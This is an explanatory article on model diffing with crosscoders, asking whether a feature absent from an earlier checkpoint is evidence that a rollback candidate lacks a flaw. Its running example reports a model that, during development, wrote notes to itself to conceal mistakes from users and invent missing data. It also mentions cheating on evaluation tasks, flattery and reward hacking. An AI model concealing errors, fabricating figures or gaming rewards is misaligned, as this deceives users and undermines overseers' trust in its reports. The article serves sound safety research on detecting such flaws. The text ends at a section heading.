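# Model diffing between a suspect AI model and an earlier version: does a missing feature show that the earlier version lacks the flaw?

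## Two versions of one model and the question a rollback raises

Model diffing compares the internals of two AI models to find what differs between them. Researchers mostly use it on an earlier and a later version of the same model, to learn what the training in between changed. When a developer discovers a flaw in a model, it can do a rollback, which means withdrawing the model and returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The developer then needs to know whether the earlier version has the same flaw. Model diffing might show this, but whether it does depends on how models store what they learn and on when the flaw arose.

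### Weights, checkpoints and training

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps, and at intervals the developer saves a copy of them all, called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that moment or resume training from there. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 model along with the training data and the checkpoints, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in 2025.

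In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It learns grammar and facts this way, and also learns in detail how people write, including people who lie. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that its reasoning models learn in this way to think at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour the designers never meant to reward.

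The suspect model is the later checkpoint, in which someone has found or strongly suspects a flaw. The rollback candidate is the earlier checkpoint that would replace it.

### Activations and features

For each piece of text a model processes, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. The individual numbers rarely mean much. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the patterns for different concepts overlap. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers. A feature is a direction that some method has learned and that often matches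 a concept.

The commonest method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, called its decoder vector, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how active that feature is on this text. The dictionary may hold a million features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly every f is zero for any one text.

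For a face drawn in keyboard characters, the autoencoder might rewrite one activation as 3 times an "eyes" direction, plus 2 times a "mouth" direction, plus 1 times a "line break" direction, with every other direction at zero. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic research that Willison quotes found a real eyes feature, which was active on the eyes of such a face, on eyes in SVG code (a format that describes pictures as text) and on eyes in prose in various languages.

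Researchers can also change a feature while the model runs, either deleting it from the activations (ablation) or adding more of it (steering), to see whether the behaviour changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a paper on comparing models before and after narrow fine-tuning, treats such interventions as a large part of what makes sparse autoencoders useful.

### Reviewing a model like a code change

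Programmers who update a large program usually review only the lines that changed, which they list with a tool called a diff. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program, where finding the security flaws is close to impossible but reading the 50 lines that changed is an ordinary task.

The proposal to treat neural networks the same way came from OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the inner workings of networks under Chris Olah. Lindsey and colleagues, Olah among them, date it to 2018 and know of no earlier statement of the problem. They hope a reviewer could judge a model's safety by concentrating on how it had changed since the last deployed model. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he wrote in 2019 after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger describes model diffing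 as a systematic way to find how models differ in "high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow a model through training. Comparing concepts matters because a list of changed weights could run to billions of entries, too many for a reviewer to read.

Hubinger's account also describes something close to a rollback. In it, Olah's main reason for looking inside networks was that it gives developers a second try. They inspect the model before release, and if it has learned something dangerous, they throw it out and start again. Hubinger adds the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. Going back to a checkpoint requires less retraining than starting again because it keeps most of the training, but the model also keeps anything dangerous it had already learned by that point.

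Model diffing became widely known in October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. It sorts its features into those the models share and those that belong to only one. A suspect-only feature is one that such a method assigns to the suspect model but not to the rollback candidate.

### The question turned round

Code review assumes that the old version was all right. Anthropic illustrates this with an encyclopedia editor who has a trusted current edition and a manuscript for the next one. The editor checks only the new entries, because any new errors must be there. Used this way, diffing shows what the later model gained. The article gives the example of GPT-4o's flattery, which a comparison with the previous version might have flagged before release.

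In a rollback, the developer already knows that the later version is bad and needs to find out which flaws the earlier version lacks. The developer therefore has to establish the trust in the earlier version that the editor started with.

Suppose an ordinary program starts deleting users' files after an update. If the update added the code that deletes them, going back to the old version removes the fault. But the old version may already have contained a careless deletion routine that nothing called, and the update may have added only the line that calls it. The diff would then contain only that line, and going back would stop the deletions but leave the routine in place, where a later call could run it again. A programmer would probably notice, because the new line contains the routine's name and anyone can look it up. The problem is harder to spot in a model because features have no such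 cross-references. A code diff also includes every change, whereas a list of differing features includes only what the method managed to learn.

### Expressed and dormant flaws

A model that hides its mistakes from users is a good running example because there is a real case. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. One was about GPT-5.6 Sol. When a task is too long for its context window, the model writes a summary so that a fresh instance can continue the work. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* describes how, during development, the model left notes for itself to conceal mistakes from users, make up missing data and hide inconsistencies between versions of source material. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță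 AI*, a Romanian report, gives the example of an agent that could not find some historical data and proposed to invent plausible figures and tell the user only if asked.

This is an expressed flaw, meaning a harmful tendency that the model shows in ordinary use or under some realistic input. Expressed flaws can still be rare. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected the behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those it monitored in the training of another model, GPT-6 Astra. If a tester read 100 summaries, chosen at random and independent of one another, the chance of seeing no case would be about 11% at the higher rate and about 76% at the lower rate. So a developer can look at an earlier checkpoint with some care, find nothing, and still have a model with an expressed flaw. Other failings are much easier to see from outside. The evaluation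 group METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same setup.

A model has a dormant flaw if it contains an inactive mechanism for a harmful tendency, and a small intervention or a little further training would activate that mechanism. Behavioural tests may never reveal the flaw, however many summaries the tester reads. This matters for rollbacks because developers usually want to train the earlier checkpoint further, perhaps on much the same tasks, and that could activate a dormant flaw within a few training steps.

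The line between a dormant flaw and mere knowledge is also blurred. Any capable model can write a story about an accountant who covers up an error, so it must represent concealment somehow. That knowledge is not itself a flaw. A model has a dormant flaw only if a small push would lead it to apply the concept to its own work when it has failed at something. What counts as a small push is partly a matter of convention, so researchers who switch a behaviour on in an earlier model have to justify how large a push they used.

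### Three histories of one flaw

Suppose a developer's newest model hides its mistakes, and the developer has a checkpoint from before the last round of reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer could also compare the two models using a complete and correct list of the mechanisms in each, with the strength of each mechanism and the inputs that activate it. Nobody has such a list. The differences it showed would depend on the flaw's history.

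The last round of training may have created the flaw. In that case, a perfect comparison would show machinery for concealment in the suspect model and nothing corresponding to it in the rollback candidate, and rolling back would remove the flaw. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that late training can add something this separate. It proves that fine-tuning a very small, two-layer network can produce a neuron for a feature that pre-training never covered while leaving the old features intact. The number of examples fine-tuning needs grows only in proportion to the dimension of the data, however many relevant features the network has already learned, whereas training from scratch needs more examples as the number of features rises. The proof does not settle how often large models acquire flaws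 this way. Even an entirely clean rollback candidate could learn concealment if the developer repeated the same training with the same rewards.

Alternatively, the flaw may already have been present in the earlier version, weak or dormant, and later training amplified it. A perfect comparison would then show the same mechanism in both models, but stronger in the suspect model or triggered by more inputs. It might show no concealment feature unique to the suspect model. The only new item could be a link from "this task has failed" to a concept of concealment that the model has had since pre-training. Or the earlier version may have a restraint that the suspect model has lost, in which case the restraint would appear among the items found only in the earlier version.

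Lindsey and colleagues give reasons to take amplification seriously. They cite results in which fine-tuned models kept using much the same mechanisms as the original models, and others in which fine-tuning only masked a capability and the masking was easy to reverse. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a few thousand of the shared features had decoder vectors that barely matched between the two models or pointed in opposing directions. They did not investigate these features in depth, but suspect that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways.

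Reinforcement learning makes this history even more likely, since a reward can only strengthen something the model has already done at least once. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol is that misleading answers earned higher rewards in training. That fits amplification well, but it does not rule out that training created the flaw. A model that samples enough text will occasionally produce almost anything, so a single chance output does not show that the model already had a mechanism for producing it.

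The last possibility is that both models have the flaw in full, and the rollback candidate hides its mistakes as readily as the suspect model does. The perfect comparison would then show no difference in concealment, and rolling back would achieve nothing. A developer could get into this position without realizing it, because a flaw can exist for some time before anyone notices it. TRT Haber reports that the training run in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its notes ended on 30 May 2026, and that a monitoring system picked them up on 9 July, 40 days later. A developer who chose a checkpoint from just before the discovery could easily choose one that already had the flaw.

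The list of differences would still have entries in such a case, and they could mislead the developer. Suppose the last round of training introduced very long tasks, and the model developed a new feature for writing summaries to a later instance. Only the suspect model would have this feature, and it would be active nearly every time the developer caught the model concealing something, because the developer was looking in the summaries. The rollback candidate would lack the feature but would still hide its mistakes in its answers to users.

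## When a missing feature counts as evidence

In that last case the rollback candidate lacks the summary-writing feature, but it would lack the feature whether or not it hid its mistakes. The developer therefore learns nothing about the flaw from the feature's absence. The general rule, which philosophers call the law of likelihood, is that an observation supports "the candidate lacks the flaw" only if it is more probable when that statement is true than when it is false:

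P(observation | candidate lacks the flaw) > P(observation | candidate has the flaw)

The vertical bar means "if". Dividing the left side by the right gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation supports the candidate. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the candidate.

The same rule applies to ordinary testing, as in the earlier case of a tester who reads 100 summaries and finds no concealment. A candidate that never conceals anything always passes this check, while one that conceals mistakes at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate passes about 11% of the time, so the ratio is about 9. At GPT-6 Astra's lower rate, the ratio is only 1.3, so the tester learns very little from a pass.

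### What an empty search is worth

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", popular among statisticians, conflicts with the likelihood rule. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. An expedition digs for the fossil of an animal intermediate in form between two species. Finding one is more probable if such an animal existed than if it did not. The chances of finding a fossil and of finding none add up to one, so finding none must be less probable if the animal existed. An expedition that completes its dig without finding a fossil therefore has at least some evidence against the animal's existence.

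Sober takes the slogan as a loose way of saying that such evidence is usually very weak. Strevens suggests another reading, which fits model diffing rather well. The expedition will certainly find nothing if the animal never existed, but if it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where it lived, how often its remains fossilised and whether the diggers chose the right place. Scientists may disagree about all of these, so they can agree that the empty search counts against the animal's existence without agreeing on how much. Strevens argues that knowing only this is worthless in practice, because nobody can say whether the animal probably never existed or the search was far too short. Strevens is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and suspects that it goes a little too far.

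Medical trials show that a search that finds nothing can mislead when nobody works out how likely it was to miss something. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they reported having calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial therefore had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they cared about was real, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

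The likelihood rule shows how little evidence supported that conclusion. By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. This trial would also have given a non-significant result 95% of the time if the difference existed, so the ratio is 1. For the same result, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have given a ratio of 9.5. Altman and Bland cite a count of 71 non-significant trials in a leading medical journal. Only 30% of them had a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

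A developer may compare two checkpoints and find no concealment feature in the earlier one. As with these researchers, that result is evidence that the feature is absent only if the method would probably have found it had it been there.

### Why the list of differences is not a test

A comparison usually produces a list of suspect-only features, which are those the method found in the suspect but not in the candidate. The candidate's apparent lack of these features is therefore no evidence that it is safe. If the list has 500 entries, the candidate will appear to lack all 500 whether or not it conceals mistakes. The probability of this result is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

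Even the number of features listed as exclusive to a model may carry no information, because researchers can set it in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba. With a standard crosscoder, it treated as exclusive to each model the 500 features whose decoder vectors were longest in that model relative to the other. This rule gives 500 features per model however similar the two models are. The paper's own variant of the crosscoder reserves a fixed share of the dictionary for exclusive features, so the researchers set that number too.

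Statisticians call the general mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise sound analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* has an example in which researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their first reading, and readings in the low group seem to have risen. Some of those neurons had a low first reading by chance, and their second reading would have been higher even without the manipulation.

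Using data twice is not always wrong, however. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket statements that it is, and quotes a qualification from Kriegeskorte and colleagues that the inference fails when the test result is not independent of the selection rule. This suggests that the developer can avoid the problem by choosing the feature for its effect on the flaw, without looking at which model the method assigned each feature to. For example, the developer can delete features from the suspect model one at a time until the concealment stops, and then look up the label of the feature whose deletion stopped it. Because that label could have been "shared", finding that it is "suspect-only" is informative.

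Researchers often work in the opposite order. *Delta-Crosscoder* ranks the non-shared features by relative decoder norm (the share of a feature's decoder length that belongs to one model), takes the top three and then steers with each to see what it does. This suits the paper's purpose of learning what fine-tuning changed. A success is also informative, because all three might have had no effect on the behaviour. But nobody steers with the shared features, so a shared feature that also drives the flaw would go unnoticed.

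### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the comparison, the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the candidate has the flaw. The developer then looks for the feature that causes concealment in the suspect model. Either the method labels this feature as suspect-only or shared, or the search finds no such feature.

| Result for the causal feature | Probability if the candidate lacks the flaw | Probability if the candidate has the flaw | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
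|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect-only label | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Shared label | 0.05 | 0.60 | 89% |
| Not found | 0.15 | 0.35 | 61% |

The last column follows from the counts in 1,000 such hypothetical rollbacks. The candidate lacks the flaw in 600 of them and has it in 400. A suspect-only label comes up in 480 of the 600 and 20 of the 400, so the candidate has the flaw in 20 of the 500 rollbacks with this label, or 4%. A shared label comes up in 30 of the 600 and 240 of the 400, so the candidate has the flaw in 240 of 270, or 89%. The search finds nothing in 90 of the 600 and 140 of the 400, so the candidate has the flaw in 140 of 230, or 61%.

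In the last row, failing to find a concealment feature raises the chance that the candidate has the flaw from 40% to 61%, so a developer who felt reassured by that result would be mistaken. The chance rises because, with these numbers, the search fails more often when the candidate has the flaw than when it doesn't. That is plausible for a method that looks only for differences, since it would tend to miss a mechanism that both models share equally.

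With another method, an empty search could be evidence for the opposite conclusion. In experiments on synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learn concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* also argues that standard crosscoders favour what the two models share and miss rare, faint changes. Such a method would tend to miss a newly created feature more often than an old one. Swapping the two "not found" probabilities in the table (and adjusting the others to fit) would lower the chance of a flaw after an empty search to 22%. So a developer can't interpret "not found" without knowing which sort of feature the method tends to miss.

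A direction can also affect a model's behaviour without matching any one feature in the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate technique to find directions in Llama for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. They compared each with all 131,072 features in their dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest match for any of the three was 0.38, yet steering with the sycophancy direction made Llama sycophantic. Several features in combination may have captured more of that direction, but a developer checking features one at a time could have missed it.

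Now suppose a poor method falsely labels the causal feature suspect-only in 40% of the cases where the candidate has the flaw, up from 5%. In the 1,000 rollbacks, 160 flawed candidates now get this label, along with the same 480 that lack the flaw. The chance of a flaw after a suspect-only label rises from 4% to 25%. If the false-label rate reached 80%, the label would not be evidence either way, because it would appear equally often with and without the flaw.

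The developer would see the same label in each case, but the cases differ in the method's error rate, which does not appear in the list of features. The fossil hunters' result likewise depends on the chance of missing the fossil, and nobody can agree on that chance. Unlike fossil hunters, researchers who study models can build pairs of models with a known answer, run the method on them and count its mistakes. The resulting error rates are better than a guess, though rates measured on planted flaws may not carry over to a flaw that arose by itself.

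### Four things that have to be true

A suspect-only label proves that the earlier version lacks the flaw only if the label is correct, the feature is the flaw's only cause, and the comparison includes prompts on which the earlier version would have shown the flaw if it had it.

**The feature causes the flaw.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that a method finds in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Finding the feature does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses it for anything. The same is true of the summary-writing feature.

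Intervening on the feature can help. If adding the feature's direction makes the model start concealing mistakes, the direction can produce the flaw. If deleting the feature stops the concealment, the suspect model depends on the feature to conceal mistakes. The case for the candidate needs the deletion result, because it assumes that a model without the feature would not have the flaw. Barez and colleagues caution that steering may affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use.

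A missing feature counts as evidence when that feature is the only cause of the flaw. If deleting the feature lowers the rate of concealment from 2.15% of summaries to 1%, something else causes the rest, and both models may have it. Barez and colleagues note that models can represent information redundantly across many components, and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

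Even if the experiment stops the concealment entirely, it does so only in the suspect model, and the candidate may conceal mistakes by other means. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists. An earlier checkpoint such as the candidate could therefore have the same flaw but use different components. It would then still hide its mistakes, even though the suspect model's feature was absent and the feature's label was correct. This premise is probably the hardest of the four to check, because work on the suspect model alone cannot establish it.

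**The feature must be correctly labeled as exclusive to the suspect model.** Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary methods currently cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that the model now represents differently. They recommend treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses that need further validation.

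On synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder variant recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false ones, some of which were shared concepts labeled as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. That seems right for an auditor looking for new dangers in a new model, who loses only some time on a false alarm. But a developer who relies on the same label to clear a rollback candidate may release a flawed model if the label is wrong. Before using an auditing method for this purpose, the developer needs to know how often it labels shared concepts as exclusive.

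A missing feature is little evidence that the earlier version lacks the flaw if the comparison never puts either model in the situation where the flaw appears. Strevens sets aside a similar case, in which a fossil expedition's truck breaks down on the way to the site. The expedition's failure to bring back fossils is not even weak evidence of their absence, because it never looked. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from general web text and half from chat. Text like the summaries in which GPT-5.6 Sol left its notes is probably rare in such a mixture.

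Researchers can improve the choice of text. *Delta-Crosscoder* has both models answer 100,000 randomly chosen prompts and then runs both models over the answers, so the text itself contains some of the changed behaviour. This should help with a flaw that affects ordinary answers, but it will not help much with one that appears only after a long task has gone wrong. The developer could add prompts on which the suspect model is known to fail, but the candidate might show the flaw somewhere else, as in the earlier example, where it concealed mistakes in answers to users but not in summaries.

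Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the four, and the doubts are independent. The probability that all four hold is then about 66%. If any of them fails, the label may be uninformative, and the chance of a flaw would still be the original 40%. The overall chance of a flaw is therefore roughly 14%. To reach the table's 4% this way, the developer would have to be about 97% sure of every premise. This calculation is rough, since the doubts are unlikely to be independent, but it gives some idea of how much checking a confident "clean" requires.

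### A small change between close relatives

A missing feature is the strongest evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacks the flaw when the two checkpoints are close together in training. Nearly everything in the suspect model is then also in the earlier one, so a fairly small set of changes must explain any difference in their behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes the changes that narrow fine-tuning makes as often small, sparse and highly localised, with the effect typically concentrated in one or two dominant features. Barez and colleagues add that many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend), arise during fine-tuning. Both points make it more likely that a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning lacks the flaw.

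Suppose a developer finds one dominant feature among the changes, deletes it from the suspect model and sees the concealment stop. Suppose the developer also runs the candidate on thousands of long, failing tasks and sees no concealment. The developer could then be fairly confident that the candidate doesn't express the flaw. But a rollback may have to undo a round of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. That is a much broader change than the narrow fine-tuning that *Delta-Crosscoder* studied, and its effects may depend on more than one or two features.

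A small change makes it easier for the developer to find what switched the flaw on, but it is also a reason for worry. Like Lindsey and colleagues, *Delta-Crosscoder* cites work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts what the model already has. To conceal a mistake, the model has to register that something went wrong, anticipate what the user will believe and produce figures that look right. If a small change was enough to make it do all this, most of the necessary machinery was probably in the candidate already.

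Barez and colleagues warn of the same danger. After their example of the confessing feature, they write that its apparent absence from the original model does not imply that the model lacks "representations that could steer it towards such behaviour". The warning appears in a survey, and they do not support it with an experiment. It is consistent with the 4% in the worked example, because the absence can be good evidence without being proof. But the worked example treated "the flaw" as one thing, so it did not separate out the dormant form, which is the form that concerns Barez and colleagues.

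Treating the two forms of flaw separately changes the example a good deal. The 40% now splits into a 20% chance of an expressed flaw and a 20% chance of a dormant one, again with invented numbers. As before, the causal feature gets a suspect-only label with probability 0.80 if the candidate has no flaw and 0.05 if it has an expressed one. For a dormant flaw, the assumed probability is 0.60. It should be high because a comparison of activations can detect almost nothing of a mechanism that stays inactive in the candidate.

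In 1,000 rollbacks, 480 candidates with no flaw, 10 with an expressed flaw and 120 with a dormant one then get a suspect-only label. Among these 610, the chance of an expressed flaw has fallen from 20% to under 2%, while the chance of a dormant flaw is still about 20%. The lower chance of an expressed flaw is valuable to a developer who plans to release the candidate as it is. If the developer plans to train the candidate further on the kind of task that produced the flaw, the chance of a dormant flaw matters more, and the comparison has hardly changed it. To learn more about a dormant flaw, the developer would have to intervene on the candidate itself, for instance by steering it with the suspect model's feature.

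## How a crosscoder decides that a feature belongs to one model

A feature is labeled suspect-only when its decoder vector for the suspect is long and its decoder vector for the rollback candidate is close to zero. These lengths are a by-product of training, which rewards only accurate, sparse descriptions of the two models' activations. Training doesn't test for flaws or for which model has which concept, so the objective itself can produce a wrong label.

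### One list of features, two sets of vectors

Researchers first run both models on the same text. For each token (a word or part of a word), they record each model's activation at a chosen layer, which gives many millions of pairs. In each pair, a_c is the candidate's activation and a_s is the suspect's.

An encoder turns each pair into a single strength f for every feature:

f = max(0, e_c · a_c + e_s · a_s + constant)

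Here e_c and e_s are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The decoder then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

a_c ≈ b_c + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

a_s ≈ b_s + f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …

Feature 1's decoder vectors are c₁ for the candidate and s₁ for the suspect. Both lines use the same strengths, so only the vectors can record a difference between the models. If a feature helps rebuild the suspect's activations but not the candidate's, its candidate vector should end up with a length near zero.

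Suppose a crosscoder has two features, and each model's activation is only two numbers. On a text about a task that has gone wrong, the candidate's activation is (4, 1) and the suspect's is (4, 3). Feature 1 stands for failed tasks. It has strength 2 on this text, and its vector is (2, 0) in both models. Feature 2 stands for concealment. It has strength 1, and its vector is (0, 1) in the candidate and (0, 3) in the suspect. With both constants at zero, the candidate's line gives 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1) and the suspect's gives 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 3) = (4, 3), so both reconstructions are exact. Both models have the concealment feature, but its vector is three times as long in the suspect, as it would be if later training had amplified an existing flaw.

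A crosscoder could reconstruct almost anything by using thousands of features at once, so training also charges for each one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = |a_c − â_c|² + |a_s − â_s|² + λ × [f₁(|c₁| + |s₁|) + f₂(|c₂| + |s₂|) + …]

The hats mark the reconstructions, the upright bars mean "length of", and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the features. Researchers call the last term an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes rather than their squares.

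As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, this penalty produces exclusive features because it adds the two lengths separately. A penalty on the joint length, √(|c|² + |s|²), would not. If a feature's suspect vector has length 3 and its candidate vector has length 0.1, removing the candidate vector lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by less than 0.002. When the lengths are added separately, training can therefore meaningfully reduce the penalty by removing even a very short vector.

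After training, researchers work out each feature's relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = |s| / (|c| + |s|)

In the example, this value is 0.5 for failed tasks and 0.75 for concealment. In real comparisons, the values cluster near 0 (candidate only), 0.5 (shared) and 1 (suspect only). The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three clusters when it compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

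Researchers choose where to set the boundaries of the clusters. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive above 0.95, where one vector is at least 19 times as long as the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8, or four times as long, in their synthetic tests. A feature whose suspect vector was ten times as long as its candidate vector would be exclusive at the 0.8 threshold but not at 0.95.

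The label also doesn't depend on the encoder. A feature can have a candidate vector of zero while its encoder still uses the candidate's activation to determine when the feature is active. The candidate would then be computing something that correlates with the feature, even though the feature is labeled as belonging only to the suspect.

### How a weak feature disappears

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clusters are largely an artefact of the L1 penalty rather than a natural boundary between what the models share and what they don't. According to the paper, the penalty can leave a feature with a decoder vector in only one model even when both models have the feature. One form of this error, called complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the earlier model.

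This happens in the example if λ is 2. With the original vectors, the concealment feature causes no reconstruction error and has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. Shortening the candidate vector from 1 to 0 adds an error of 1 but lowers the penalty by 2, and so does shortening the suspect vector from 3 to 2. Together, these changes reduce the sum of error and penalty from 8 to 6. Shortening the suspect vector further would increase the error by more than it lowered the penalty.

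The concealment feature's decoder vector now has length 2 in the suspect and 0 in the candidate, so its relative decoder norm has risen from 0.75 to 1. The candidate has not changed. Its activation still contains the concealment component, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it. The failed-task feature's vectors also get shorter, but by the same amount in both models, so its relative decoder norm stays at 0.5.

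For a feature with strength 1, the penalty shortens each vector by λ/2, and any vector of length λ/2 or less becomes zero. This matters for a rollback because a flaw that is weak in the candidate and strong in the suspect can then get the same label as a flaw that first appeared in later training. The developer could therefore miss a flaw that the candidate already has.

### How one concept becomes two features

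Minder and colleagues call the other error latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature), and it can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has a vector of length 2 in each model. A single shared feature with strength 1 adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the sum that λ multiplies. The crosscoder could instead learn two features that are active on the same texts, one with only a candidate vector and the other with only a suspect vector. These add (2 + 0) + (0 + 2) = 4 and give identical reconstructions, so the loss is the same. If the crosscoder learns the pair, the feature with only a suspect vector is falsely labeled suspect-only.

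More realistically, a concept is active in both models on some texts and in only one of them on others. An accurate dictionary would need three features: one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the suspect model does, and one for texts where only the earlier version does. The L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with two features, one per model, which also frees a place in the dictionary. The suspect-only feature is then active both on texts where only the suspect model uses the concept and on texts where both models use it, but it has only one label.

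Minder and colleagues saw this in practice when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs in which one feature belonged only to the base model, the other belonged only to the chat model, and the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, while in others the contexts overlapped substantially.

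A developer who finds a suspect-only concealment feature can therefore do a quick check by searching the candidate-only features for one that points in the same direction. If the two features are active on the same texts, the "suspect-only" label is false. If they are active on different texts, the candidate has the concept but uses it in other contexts, which could be a sign of a dormant flaw or of ordinary knowledge about concealment.

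### Measuring the feature a second time

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues go back to the candidate's own activations with a method called Latent Scaling. It takes the feature's suspect vector s and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits a model's activations whenever the feature is active:

β = Σ f (s · a) / (|s|² × Σ f²)

The sums run over all the tokens in the sample. Researchers calculate β once with the candidate's activations and once with the suspect's, then divide the first by the second to get a ratio ν. A ν near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in the candidate, and one near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

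After shrinkage, the suspect's vector for the concealment feature in the example is (0, 2). The best multiple of this vector is 0.5 for the candidate's activation (4, 1) and 1.5 for the suspect's (4, 3), so ν is 0.5/1.5, or one third. This is the true ratio between the two models, which the relative decoder norm of 1 did not show.

A ratio of one third can mean more than one thing, though. Minder and colleagues show that in a simple case β is the strength of the concept multiplied by the probability that it is present when the feature is active. So the candidate might have the concept at a third of the strength every time, or at full strength a third of the time. A developer would probably worry more about the second, because then on some texts the candidate does just what the suspect does.

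Researchers can also use Latent Scaling to identify which error occurred, by repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the earlier model's activation and on the part it failed to reconstruct. The feature shows up in the unreconstructed part after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other features have supplied it.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. Here the base model corresponds to the rollback candidate and the chat model to the suspect. The L1 crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Of these, 2,132 had a ν above 0.6, so they were clearly present in the base model too. Only 13 had a ν below 0.2. The remaining 1,031 were in between, like the concealment feature in the example.

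Two thirds of the labels were therefore false. The same crosscoder put 53,569 features in the shared group, so only about 4% of the features clearly present in both models received a false chat-only label. The 4% figure is closer to the false-label rate required for the likelihood argument. If a typical shared feature caused the flaw, a 4% error rate might be tolerable. But complete shrinkage selects features that are weaker in the earlier model, and these include a feature whose flaw was amplified by later training. The false-label rate for such features could be far above 4%, and the Gemma experiment does not measure it.

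### Choosing the strongest features instead

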